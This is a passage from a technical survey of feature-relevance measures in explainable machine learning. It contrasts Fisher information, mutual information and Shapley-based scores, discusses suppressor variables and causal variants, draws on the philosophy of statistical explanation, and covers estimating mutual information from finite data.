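Fisher information with respect to the input describes one point, whereas mutual information averages over all cases. Suppose a model outputs 90% when a feature is above its median and 10% otherwise. The feature carries 0.53 bit about the output, but its Fisher information is zero at every input except the threshold, where the derivative does not exist. All decision trees have the same problem, because their outputs are constant between thresholds.

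Conversely, a feature can have a high Fisher score because the model responds very steeply to it, while knowing its value removes little uncertainty because it hardly varies among real cases. A feature that the model ignores has a Fisher score of zero, even if it carries information about the output.

Fisher scores also depend on units. Suppose that in a loan model, the predicted log-odds of repayment rise by 0.05 for each year of age and by 0.00005 for each dollar of salary. Age then scores a million times higher than salary. If the bank records salary in thousands of dollars, the two features score the same, although every prediction is unchanged. Mutual information is the same in either unit. Multiplying each Fisher score by the feature's variance removes the dependence on units, but the result then depends on the population in which the variance is measured. Among applicants with similar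 salaries, salary would score low even if it had a large weight in the model.

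## Whether a feature unrelated to the target can be relevant

The measures described so far give different results for X2, the feature in the noise-cancelling example that is independent of the target but lets a model subtract the noise from X1. The table lists these results. It also gives the error rate of a model that predicts the sign of X1 + X2 when one feature's values are shuffled between records.

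| Measure | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the target | 0.5 bit | 0 |
| Conditional mutual information, given the other feature | 1 bit | 0.5 bit |
| Shapley share of the information | 0.75 bit | 0.25 bit |
| Kohavi and John's classes | Strongly relevant | Strongly relevant |
| Errors after shuffling the feature | 50% | 25% |
| Fisher information, logistic model with equal weights | Same as X2 | Same as X1 |

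Only mutual information with the target assigns X2 zero relevance. Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and their colleagues argue that an explanation should also assign it zero relevance.

### The argument from association

They argue that readers of an explanation take a high score as a sign that the feature is associated with the target. Popular methods also give high scores to suppressor variables, which have no such association, and so mislead readers.

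The premise about readers is plausible, but *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* presents it as a belief and does not test it on people. The paper illustrates the premise with a variant of the blood pressure example, in which the normal level of a blood marker depends on sex but the risk of disease does not. A doctor who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk, and a doctor who knows that it does not may wrongly conclude that the model is faulty.

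Haufe and colleagues turn the premise into a formal requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if any statistically significant non-zero score for a feature implies that the feature and the target are dependent:

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent

The implication runs in one direction only, so a method with the property may still give zero to a feature that is associated with the target. Even a method that gives every feature zero would have the property. The property also does not limit the size of nonzero scores. Haufe and colleagues therefore call it necessary but not sufficient.

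Their main example has two features with normally distributed noise. The target Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

X1 = Y + H1, X2 = H2

where H1 and H2 have standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. The best linear classifier has the weights

w1 = α, w2 = −αc s1/s2, with α = 1/√(1 + (c s1/s2)²)

The factor α only scales the weights to a standard length. X2 has a weight of zero only if the two noise terms are uncorrelated. For variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so X2, which is independent of the target, has the slightly larger weight in absolute value. Adding X2 to X1 raises the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 97%.

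Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that common methods give to this classifier. Gradients return the weights themselves, and LIME returns approximately proportional values. SHAP with the marginal removal rule multiplies each weight by the feature's value. With the conditional rule, X2's score is still non-zero and also depends on the value of X1. Permutation importance, measured by squared error, gives X2 a score of 2α²c²s1². Counterfactual explanations, which find the nearest input with a different decision, change X2 as well as X1.

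Four approaches gave X2 a score of exactly zero. Pattern uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, while FIRM and M-plots are based on how the average output varies with a single feature. These three give zero because the classifier's output is uncorrelated with X2. The fourth is a Shapley value that divides the explained variance using the weights of the full model. It gives X2 a non-zero score if the analyst instead trains a separate model for every set of features, as its inventors intended.

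### The 2021 benchmark

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* compared explanation methods on 100 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. A signal that depended on the class appeared in the upper left and lower left of the images, and a distractor independent of the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier could therefore use the upper right to subtract the distractor from the upper left. The paper scored each method by how well it separated the pixels containing the signal from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

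LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifier was almost perfect. Pattern, FIRM and two extensions of Pattern to neural networks approached 1, and SHAP fell in between. The permutation methods assigned much more importance to the upper right, which held only the distractor, than to the lower left, which held only the signal.

This benchmark identifies the methods that lack the statistical association property, but it can't show that they describe the classifier wrongly, because it counts a pixel as important exactly when the pixel is associated with the class, and the classifier did use the upper right. The neural-network versions of Pattern were among the most successful methods, but their maps for a single image barely resembled that image and closely matched the average maps for the whole dataset. They seem to have described the data more than the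 individual prediction.

### What an explanation without X2 leaves out

The argument for crediting X2 is that it makes a more accurate predictor possible. In the noise-cancelling example, the best predictor is right 75% of the time with X1 alone and always right with both features, so an explanation of the model that leaves out X2 is incomplete.

Suppose X2 comes from a sensor that gets stuck at +1. The model then predicts +1 whenever X1 is 0, and is wrong in one case out of four. An engineer who had read that X2 was irrelevant would have no reason to check the sensor.

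Haufe and colleagues claim that interventions on X2 would not affect the model's output in this example. That is true if the noise itself changes, because X1 then moves by the same amount in the opposite direction and the sum stays equal to Y. But the output can change if only the recorded value of X2 changes, for instance because a clerk enters the wrong age. With X1 = 0, changing the recorded X2 from +1 to −1 reverses the prediction.

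Protected attributes such as sex raise the same issue. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may give sex a non-zero weight only to remove sex-related variation from another feature, so a high score does not prove discrimination. A regulator would still want to know that the model uses sex before asking why. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* acknowledges that knowing a feature's influence on the output can help with debugging a model. It suggests reporting only features that are both influential and associated with the target, but this would again leave out X2.

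The property also excludes some features that are clearly relevant. A staircase light with a switch at each end is an example of exclusive-or, because flipping either switch always changes the light. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, a method with the statistical association property must give both switches a score of zero. Martin and Haufe (2026) accept in *cc-Shapley* that, for this reason, scores for single features are insufficient.

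The 2021 benchmark paper calls such exact cancellations rather irrelevant in practice. The cancellation fails if one switch is up 60% of the time, because the other switch then becomes associated with the light. But a suppressor's exact independence from the target is just as easily broken, and Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target. If X2 agreed with Y in 50.1% of cases, the property would permit any score for X2. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the correct score for such a feature is unclear.

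### Suppressors and causes can have the same data

Let A and B be the positions of the switches and L the state of the light, each written as +1 or −1, so that L = A × B. Multiplying both sides by A gives B = A × L. The same data could therefore come from a different situation, in which L is a hidden state, B is a measurement of it, and A is noise that randomly reverses the measurement. In that situation A is a suppressor, and changing it has no effect on L. Every entropy and mutual information is the same in both situations, so no score that uses only these quantities can distinguish a suppressor from a cause.

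Martin and Haufe conclude that relevance scores require causal knowledge. They represent this knowledge as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A variable with two arrows pointing into it is a collider. Two independent causes of a collider become dependent once someone knows the collider's value, because one cause can account for that value without the other.

They illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. The measured blood glucose is

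G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate intake and Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the reading is 129. If the patient ate 35 grams of carbohydrates, the probability of diabetes is 91%. If they ate 85 grams, it is 0.3%, because the breakfast accounts for the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, which a reader could mistake for evidence that it protects against diabetes.

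Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley, distinguishes between the feature under study and the other features that form its context. It treats the context as if an experimenter had set it, rather than as something observed. For a feature Xⱼ and a context S, the contribution is

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The notation do(S) means setting the features in S from outside, which cuts them off from their usual causes. If someone sets the glucose reading to 129 by hand, the reading no longer depends on diabetes or breakfast, so breakfast provides no information about diabetes and scores zero. Under the same rule, A gets a nonzero score when the two switches control the light, and zero when B is a noisy measurement.

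In the noise-cancelling example, cc-Shapley gives X2 a score of zero, but the scores no longer add up to the prediction. When X1 = 0 and X2 = +1, the best prediction is +1 and the average prediction is 0, so the scores should sum to 1, but they sum to 0.5, all of it from X1. The method also needs a causal graph without hidden common causes, which analysts rarely have.

### True to the model or true to the data

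A suppressor has no association with the target, but the model uses it. The reverse case is an unused feature that is correlated with features the model uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examined this case with a linear model that predicted whether 25,535 people in a US health survey would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI).

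With the marginal removal rule, BMI scored zero. With the conditional rule, it received credit and the scores of the other features fell, because a person's BMI is informative about their waist. Suppose a model returns waist circumference, which has a correlation of 0.9 with BMI, and a person is one standard deviation above average on both. If the explanation method reveals BMI first, the expected output rises by 0.9 standard deviations, and revealing the waist adds 0.1. If it reveals the waist first, the output rises by 1 and BMI adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives BMI 0.45 and waist 0.55.

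Chen and colleagues note that this can help detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute, though checking correlations would also work. A drawback is that the scores depend on which unused columns the analyst includes.

Critics of the conditional rule propose a stricter dummy axiom, under which a feature must score zero if changing it never changes the model's output. Shapley's original axiom does not require BMI to score zero, because under the conditional rule BMI adds to the worth of some sets of features.

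Critics of the marginal rule object that it creates impossible inputs, such as a high BMI combined with the waist of a very thin person. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's output for them may be a poor guide to its output for real people.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application, and test this on two problems. In one, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending platform LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their Shapley values and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. But this result follows almost directly from the method, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times its distance from the average, and this is how much the log-odds fall when the feature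 is set to its average.

The other problem used real gene activity from patients with leukaemia and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The researchers trained a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional rule found more of the 40 genes at every position in the ranking, because it also assigned relevance to genes that the model had dropped. When they trained an elastic net instead, the model itself spread its weights over correlated genes. So part of the conditional rule's advantage came from correcting for the choice of model.

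A rule that is "true to the data" in this sense can still credit a feature that has no association with the target. For a model that predicts the sign of X1 + X2, both rules credit the suppressor. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the rules as controversial.

### The causal argument for the marginal rule

Wilming and colleagues report that Janzing and colleagues (2020) defended the marginal rule with a causal model. The argument treats an explanation as a question about what would happen to the output if someone changed an input. Inside the model, each input can affect the output, but no input affects another. Correlations between inputs come from the world outside the model. Setting one input therefore leaves the distribution of the others as it was, and the expected output is

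E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = Σ p(x_rest) f(x_S, x_rest)

where x_rest stands for the values of the remaining features. This is the marginal rule. The conditional rule would instead use p(x_rest | x_S), which mistakes what an input reveals about the other inputs for an effect on them. On this view BMI must score zero, because typing a different BMI into the computer changes nothing.

One reply accepts the causal framing but intervenes on the features in the world, where they can affect each other, rather than on the model's inputs. If age raises blood pressure, changing age indirectly affects the output of a model that reads only blood pressure. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that the marginal rule leaves out these effects, and proposes intervening on a causal graph of the features. The result agrees with the marginal rule when a common cause explains the correlation between two features,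 as Janzing and colleagues would expect, but can differ from both rules when one feature causes the other.

For example, suppose age and blood pressure have a correlation of 0.6, entirely because age affects blood pressure, and a patient is one standard deviation above average on both. The table gives the score of the feature that the model does not use.

| Model | Unread feature | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
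|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns blood pressure | Age | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Returns age | Blood pressure | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The causal version credits age for its effect on blood pressure but does not credit blood pressure for revealing age. However, it still credits suppressors. For a linear model that returns X1 + X2, it gives X2 half of its value, because the causal version explains the model's output. Martin and Haufe's version avoids this because it concerns the target, which X2 does not affect.

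### Causal strength in bits

Analysts can also measure information under interventions. Ay and Polani defined information flow in 2008 as the mutual information between a cause and an effect when an experimenter sets the cause while holding other variables at chosen values. Suppose a bank's model approves applicants whose income in dollars is above the median, and the dataset also lists income in euros. An experimenter who fixes the euro column and varies the dollar column can change the decision, so the information flow from the dollar column is 1 bit. The flow from the euro column is zero. Information flow can therefore identify which of the two columns the model uses. Conditional mutual information cannot, because it is zero for each column given its duplicate.

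Tan (2025), in *Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers*, uses this measure to train a selector for images. Where L2X maximises I(X_S;Y), Tan's selector maximises

I(X_S;Y | X_rest)

where Y is the classifier's prediction and X_rest contains the patches it leaves out. By the chain rule, this amounts to choosing the patches whose absence leaves the remaining image least informative about the prediction.

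Tan proves that this quantity equals the information flow from the selected patches to the prediction. The proof assumes that observing the remaining patches is equivalent to setting them. That does not hold if both groups of patches have a common cause, and neighbouring patches usually do, because they show parts of the same object. The two income columns have the same structure, and for them the two quantities are 0 and 1 bit. Unlike information flow, the selector's quantity is not a causal measure in such cases.

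Tan estimates the objective by calculating entropies from the similarities between images in a small batch, which avoids training the second network that L2X uses. The experiments covered 14 pairs of classes, such as the digits 3 and 8 or birds and trucks. Tan hid everything except the selected patches and checked how often the classifier kept its original answer. With four patches shown, the rate for 3 and 8 was 95.1% for Tan's method, 94.5% for INVASE and 94.0% for L2X. For birds and trucks, with 20% of the pixels shown, the rates were 60.8%, 58.2% and 51.3%.

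Tan's method ranked first for every pair, but it beat INVASE by less than one percentage point on all the digit tasks. The test also measures only whether the selected patches are sufficient to keep the answer, not their causal strength. Measuring causal strength would require changing the selected patches, leaving the others alone, and checking whether the answer changes.

### Which score suits which purpose

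A score used to check a model should respond to whatever the model reads, so X2 should score above zero. Shuffling, Fisher information and the marginal rule all do this. An analyst who finds a sensitive attribute this way still needs to know its role in the data, because the same weight can exploit an association or cancel unwanted variation. The conditional rule can also flag attributes that the model uses only through substitutes.

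Someone looking for associations with a disease needs to treat X2 the opposite way. The statistical association property suits this purpose, and mutual information with the target has it by definition. The search does not require a model. In the linear benchmark, the covariance between each pixel and the class was enough. To find features that work only in combination, like the two switches, the researcher has to test sets of features. The conditional rule is useful when a model has picked one gene from a correlated group, but the researcher should then check each candidate's own association with the target, because the rule also counts suppressors as relevant.

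Choosing interventions requires causal knowledge, and a feature's association with the target is neither sufficient nor necessary. In the noise-cancelling example, X1 carries half a bit of information about Y, but Y causes X1, so changing X1 cannot change Y. Each light switch carries no information by itself, yet flipping it always changes the light. The light-switch example contradicts Haufe and colleagues' claim that the statistical association property is necessary for all of these purposes, at least when the cancellation is exact.

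The person also has to decide whether to change the model's output or the target. An applicant who wants a loan can use the marginal rule to find out which entries count against them, if they can change one entry without affecting the others. A bank that wants fewer defaults cannot rely on the same scores, because changing an entry may improve the prediction without making the applicant more likely to repay. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues, who showed that reliable recommendations for changing a decision generally require the complete causal model behind the features, which observational data alone cannot identify.

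## Whether information about a decision amounts to an explanation of it

Philosophers of science debated in the 1960s and 1970s whether facts that reveal an event also explain it. Their examples were diseases, storms and flagpoles, but the arguments apply to predictive models too.

### Statistical relevance

Carl Hempel's account, the usual starting point, held that explaining an event means showing there was good reason to expect it. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, replied with the example of a man who takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Every man who takes the pills avoids pregnancy, so there was good reason to expect the outcome, but the pills have nothing to do with it. In information-theoretic terms, whether a man takes the pills provides zero bits of information about whether he becomes pregnant.

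Salmon concluded that an explanation should cite the facts that change the probability of the event. Such an explanation divides a population into classes, gives the probability of the event in each, and states which class the case belongs to. No further fact may change the probability within a class. The probability does not have to be high. Paresis, a late complication of syphilis, occurs only in untreated people, yet 72 in 100 untreated people never develop late symptoms, according to figures Salmon cites. In his view, the infection still explains the paresis.

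Shalizi's *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances* restates the idea in terms of an outcome Y and a set of variables that might predict Y, which brings it close to feature selection. Grouping together inputs that give Y the same probabilities loses no mutual information with Y. But for a deterministic yes/no model, this grouping produces only two classes, the inputs the model accepts and the inputs it rejects. Telling rejected applicants that they belong to the rejected class gives them full information about the decision without explaining it. An explanation also has to describe the classes in terms other than the decision itself.

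James Greeno proposed in 1970 to score a statistical theory by the information it transmits, which is the mutual information between the explanatory conditions and the outcomes. Woodward (1987), in *On an Information-Theoretic Model of Explanation*, objects that explanatory power should not depend on how common the conditions are. Suppose a quarter of the people with an infection develop a complication and nobody else does. If half the population is infected, infection carries 0.14 bit of information about who develops the complication. If 1% is infected, it carries 0.02 bit, although the connection between infection and complication is the same.

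Woodward also objects to the measure's dependence on the size of the conditional probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* describes a coin that lands heads 90% of the time when someone tosses it and otherwise has an even chance of lying heads up. If someone tosses it half the time, knowing whether it was tossed provides 0.15 bit of information about the outcome. With a bias of 60% instead of 90%, it would provide 0.007 bit, even though the toss and the bias are all there is to know in both cases.

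On Salmon's account, a coin toss explains both heads and tails, so the same facts can explain an outcome and its opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests avoiding this result by taking statistical theories to explain probabilities rather than single outcomes. The features in a medical model would then explain why a patient's risk was 30%, but not why that patient died.

### The barometer and the storm

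Mutual information is symmetric, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), but explanation seems to go in only one direction. A falling barometer and a coming storm carry information about each other, but neither explains the other, because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both.

For example, suppose the pressure drops on 20% of days. Storms occur on 70% of those days and on 5% of the others, and the barometer is right about the pressure 95% of the time. The pressure carries 0.27 bits of information about whether a storm occurs, and the barometer carries 0.21 bits, so a ranking by mutual information places the barometer close behind the pressure, which is the cause.

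Salmon dealt with this case through a relation called screening off, which he took from Hans Reichenbach. The pressure screens off the barometer because the barometer adds nothing for someone who knows the pressure:

I(barometer; storm | pressure) = 0

The pressure still adds 0.07 bit of information for someone who knows the barometer reading, so screening off is not symmetric, and Salmon could discard the barometer without relying on a separate notion of cause.

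But screening off does not in general identify causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same relations would hold if the barometer reading caused the pressure to drop and the pressure caused the storm. Salmon also had to go beyond observed frequencies in an example where two actors fall ill after eating spoiled food and the theatre cancels the performance. The food does not screen off the cancellation from their illness, because the cancellation is further evidence that both actors are ill. Salmon therefore imagined an experimenter who decides whether the performance goes ahead regardless of anyone's health, so that the cancellation carries no further information about the illness. The do(S) notation in cc-Shapley expresses the same kind of experiment.

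Salmon wrote that he would have serious misgivings about his account if nobody could define causation statistically, and by 1984 he had given up trying to do so. His later causal mechanical model explains an event by tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it, but it does not identify which properties of those processes are relevant to the event. When a chalked cue strikes a billiard ball, the ball picks up both momentum and a chalk mark, and passes both on to the next ball it hits. Christopher Hitchcock pointed out in 1995 that tracing these processes does not show that only the momentum matters for the motion.

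A record of every multiplication in a neural network would be a complete causal history of the decision, but it would not show which features mattered. Measures of relevance show which features mattered, but not the causal direction, which the record would provide.

### Weight of evidence

Greeno's measure averages over all cases, whereas people often ask about one. The statistician I. J. Good used a measure of how strongly a single piece of evidence e supports a hypothesis h over its negation:

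W(h:e) = log₂ [p(e|h) / p(e|not h)]

Good called it the weight of evidence. It equals the amount by which e raises the log-odds of h.

Suppose 10% of borrowers default, and a missed payment appears in the records of 60% of those who default and 15% of those who repay. The missed payment then has a weight of log₂(0.6/0.15) = 2 bits in favour of default. This multiplies the odds of default by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, and raises its probability from 10% to 31%. If half of all borrowers defaulted and the other two percentages stayed the same, the weight would still be 2 bits, but the pointwise mutual information would fall from 1.6 bits to 0.7.

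The measure suits naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class. To get the log-odds of a prediction, such a classifier starts with the log-odds before any evidence and adds one weight for each feature. A lender could give an applicant the whole calculation as a list, for example 2 bits towards default for the missed payment and 1 bit against it for a long period of employment. Replacing "not h" with a specific rival hypothesis gives the evidence for one diagnosis over another.

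If features depend on each other within classes, each weight must account for the features already on the list, so their order affects the scores. In the noise-cancelling example with X1 = 0 and X2 = +1, whichever feature comes first has a weight of zero. The second has an infinite weight because it makes Y certain.

The weight of evidence does not solve the barometer problem. With the figures above, the barometer's fall has a weight of 2.7 bits in favour of a storm.

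### What the user already knows

These measures describe an observer who knows all the probabilities but nothing about the case. A real user usually knows something about the case already. Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, represent this knowledge by a user summary u, a number that the user could work out from the features. It might be the prediction of a simpler model that the user has in mind. From a permitted set of explanations, they choose the e that maximises

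I(e; ŷ | u)

where ŷ is the model output. L2X maximises the same quantity without the condition on u.

In the noise-cancelling example, suppose the model outputs X1 + X2 and an explanation can show only one feature. The table gives the number of bits of information each feature would add for different users.

| What the user already knows | Gain from X1 | Gain from X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the case | 0.5 | 0 |
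| X1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X2 | 1 | 0 |

A user who knows only one of X1 and X2 should see the other, because an explanation showing the one they already know would be worthless to them.

If the features are normally distributed and both the output and the summary are linear functions of them, the problem becomes a regression. The method predicts ŷ from u and at most s features, and explains the model with the features that minimise

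average of (ŷ − αu − Σ βᵢxᵢ)²

With many features, checking every set is infeasible, so Jung and Nardelli suggest the lasso, which penalises the size of the coefficients instead of limiting their number. The user has to provide a summary for every training record.

The experiment used an aerial photograph of Helsinki, and a model predicted the brightness of a pixel from nearby pixels. A formula that averaged the brightness of those nearby pixels stood in for the user, so the experiment did not test the method on people.

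In *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Karner (2026) points out that this implementation selects the same features for every input. Karner combines the objective with L2X so that the explanation can differ between inputs, and lets the user's summary differ too. For example, a user of an image classifier might mark the part of an animal's body that they think decides the prediction. The explanation then adds the features most informative beyond that part.

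Karner tested the method on simulated users with different levels of understanding. Exact solutions gave informative explanations for a wide range of these users. However, Karner concludes that no computationally practical version can rule out encoding, in which the choice of features reveals the prediction.

The studies with people that Karner reviews give mixed support to personalisation. Personalised explanations of the hints in a tutoring program improved students' learning. In a study of 149 people who saw explanations of a hate-speech detector, personal characteristics made little difference to how they understood the explanations or engaged with them. The researchers looked at characteristics such as age and personality, so the result provides little evidence about adapting explanations to what a user already knows about a model.

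### Information that a person can use

Suppose a doctor has a patient's complete record, so that u contains every feature. The features determine the model's output, so H(ŷ|u) = 0, and therefore I(e;ŷ|u) = 0 for every explanation e. Yet the doctor may have no idea what the model will predict. I(e;ŷ|u) doesn't reflect this because ordinary mutual information assumes an observer who can carry out any calculation.

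Xu and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020 that drops this assumption. It begins with a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use. The usable information in X about Y is the amount by which X reduces the log loss of the best predictor in this set:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves without X, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest with X. If V contains every possible predictor, their difference is ordinary mutual information.

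Encrypted data show the difference between containing information and making it usable. In public-key encryption, the encrypted text and the public key together determine the message, so they contain all of its information in Shannon's sense. An eavesdropper with limited computing time can extract almost none of it. Decryption raises the usable information from almost zero to the full amount without increasing the mutual information, because no calculation on data can create information about the message.

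An explanation can do the same for a model's decision. In the staircase example, the positions of two switches determine whether the light is on. An observer who can only add up separate evidence from each switch, as a logistic model does, has no usable information about the light. If the observer learns from an explanation whether the positions match, the usable information rises to 1 bit, even though the observer already knew both positions.

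The amount of usable information can also depend on which variable is used to predict the other. A computer can quickly multiply two large primes, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. This asymmetry comes from the difficulty of the calculation, not from causation, so it does not rule out the barometer, which anyone can read, as an explanation. To apply the measure to explanations for people, a researcher would also need a set V that describes what people can work out, and a logistic model is at best a rough substitute.

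### Explanation as compression

Another approach looks for short descriptions. Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation of some data minimises

length of the explanation + length of the data given the explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a swinging pendulum. An equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce its position at any time, whereas a series of random numbers has no description shorter than the series itself.

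In 2024, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey applied the principle to sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry stands for one concept. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations of 8 bits each, or 8,000 bits in total, and the autoencoder describes them with 40 entries from a dictionary of 16,384. Naming each entry takes 14 bits and giving its strength takes 8, so the description takes 880 bits, plus whatever is needed to correct the remaining error.

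Counting only the active entries would be misleading, because a dictionary with a separate entry for every input would need just one entry each time, and that entry would only label the input. Description length avoids this problem because it also includes the size of the dictionary, which is part of the explanation.

But short descriptions are not always explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. They require explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, to give a step-by-step causal account that evidence could refute, in terms of components that exist in the network. They contrast this with statistical relevance, under which shark attacks could "explain" ice cream sales.

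An explanation can predict a network's outputs without matching its intermediate steps. For example, one network could determine whether a row of coins has an odd number of heads by counting the heads, while another could switch between "odd" and "even" at each head. An explanation that describes counting would predict every output of both networks but would be wrong about how the second one works.

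Mutual information has a limited role in this account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria for whether a network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry enough information about the property for a simple classifier to detect it. Removing this information must make the network worse at its task, and inserting it into the activations for another input must make the network more likely to mistake that input for one with the property. If a layer in a loan model carried information about postcode that later layers ignored, it would meet only the first criterion.

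In their view, the best explanation also depends on the person's concepts and goals. Someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly.

Explanations of language models often consist of highlighted words in the input. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: whether it reflects the model's computation, whether people find it understandable, and whether it helps them reach their goals. High mutual information between the highlighted words and the output guarantees none of these. The selection of words may itself encode the answer, and informative words may still puzzle a reader. In one of Sun's fact-checking examples, the highlighted words are "Rodney", "California" and "USA". The prediction is supported by the correspondence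 between "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence, but the list does not show this correspondence.

### Necessary but not sufficient?

The barometer and zip file examples suggest that an explanation has to be informative, but that being informative is not enough. Both claims can be challenged.

A cause that never varies is the best counterexample to the view that an explanation must carry information about the decision. Suppose a bank's model rejects everyone from one postcode, and for a year all applicants come from there. Every decision that year is a rejection, so the entropy of the output is zero and no feature can carry information about it, yet the postcode explains every rejection. This is a limiting case of Woodward's objection about common conditions.

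A defender of the requirement that explanations be informative can reply that an applicant who asks "Why did the bank reject me?" wants a comparison with applicants the bank would have accepted. Experimentally varying the postcode changes the decision, so the information flow from postcode to decision is positive. The defender can therefore keep the requirement, but only across the cases the applicant wants to compare, which the data may not contain.

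The requirement must also refer to what the person knew before the decision. As Salmon notes, people usually ask for an explanation when they already know that the event occurred, so no further fact can change its probability. If the user summary in Jung and Nardelli's formula included the decision, every explanation would score zero.

The claim that information is not sufficient for explanation seems easier to defend, but the barometer is a weaker counterexample for models than for the weather, because a model's inputs do cause its output and an analyst can vary them at will. Someone who knew how the output responds to every possible change in the inputs could say which changes would have led to a different decision. Salmon asked, "What more could one ask of an explanation?" about an account that supplies every relevant probability.

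A person asking for an explanation could want a general rule. A model with 30 yes/no features has more than a billion possible inputs, and a table of the output for each would describe its behaviour completely. Applicants could look up their own row and see what would happen if one entry changed, but they would not learn what the rejected cases have in common. Usable information does not measure what is missing, because anyone who can search the table can predict every output.

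The table also leaves out the mechanism. The network that counts heads and the one that switches between "odd" and "even" have identical tables. Information about the effects of changes could be enough for an applicant who only wants to know which entry to change. But an engineer who wants to repair the network needs to know the mechanism, because the same damaged component could cause different errors in the two networks.

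## Estimating information from finite data and limited model queries

Analysts have a limited number of records and can run a model only a limited number of times. They therefore never have the complete real-world probability distribution, and they can rarely tabulate all of the model's outputs. Both limits affect every relevance score that relies on entropy or mutual information.

### Counting

The simplest method counts how often each combination of values occurs, treats the shares as probabilities, and puts them into the formula for mutual information. The result, called the plug-in estimate, is too high on average. In 100 pairs of independent coin flips, the four combinations rarely occur in exactly the proportions that independence implies, and any deviation looks like dependence. The true mutual information is zero and the estimate can't be negative, so errors in different samples don't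 cancel.

For conditional mutual information, the average excess is approximately

|Z| (|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / 2N nats

where N is the number of records and |X|, |Y| and |Z| are the numbers of values that each variable can take. The formula follows from a standard statistical test. If X and Y are independent given Z, then 2N times the plug-in estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with |Z|(|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) degrees of freedom, and the mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom.

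For the 100 pairs of coin flips, the excess is only 0.007 bit. But in Mielniczuk's example of ten yes/no features and 1,000 records, Z has 1,024 combinations of values. If X and Y are also yes/no variables, the formula gives an excess of 0.51 nat, or 0.74 bit. A feature can provide at most 1 bit of information about a yes/no target.

The formula is already unreliable at this point, because it assumes many records per combination and there is only about one. Suppose all 1,024 combinations are equally likely. For a useless feature, where X and Y are independent fair coin flips, the plug-in estimate averages 0.16 bit instead of 0. For a perfect feature, where Y is an exact copy of X, it averages 0.37 bit instead of 1, partly because more than a third of the records are alone in their combination and add nothing to the estimate.

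*Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) derives error margins for variables with a limited number of values, based on how far the observed distribution may be from the true one. If that distance could be large, the interval runs from zero to the logarithm of the number of values, a range that contains the mutual information whatever the data.

### Four kinds of estimator

Counting doesn't work for continuous features, because no two records share a value. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger proposed an alternative in 2004 that uses distances between records:

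1. For each record, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The distance between two records is the difference in X or the difference in Y, whichever is larger.
2. Count how many other records lie within that distance in X alone (n_X) and in Y alone (n_Y).
3. Combine the counts in the formula ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_X + 1) + ψ(n_Y + 1)].

Here ψ is the digamma function, and ψ(x) is close to ln(x − 1/2). With 1,000 records and k = 3, the estimate is close to zero if about 50 records are within the distance in X and about 50 in Y, as it should be for independent variables. If only 10 are within the distance in each, the estimate is about 3.1 nats, because records that are close in X also tend to be close in Y. A later version estimates conditional mutual information by comparing records with similar values of Z in the same way, but with many conditioning features even the nearest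 records are far apart.

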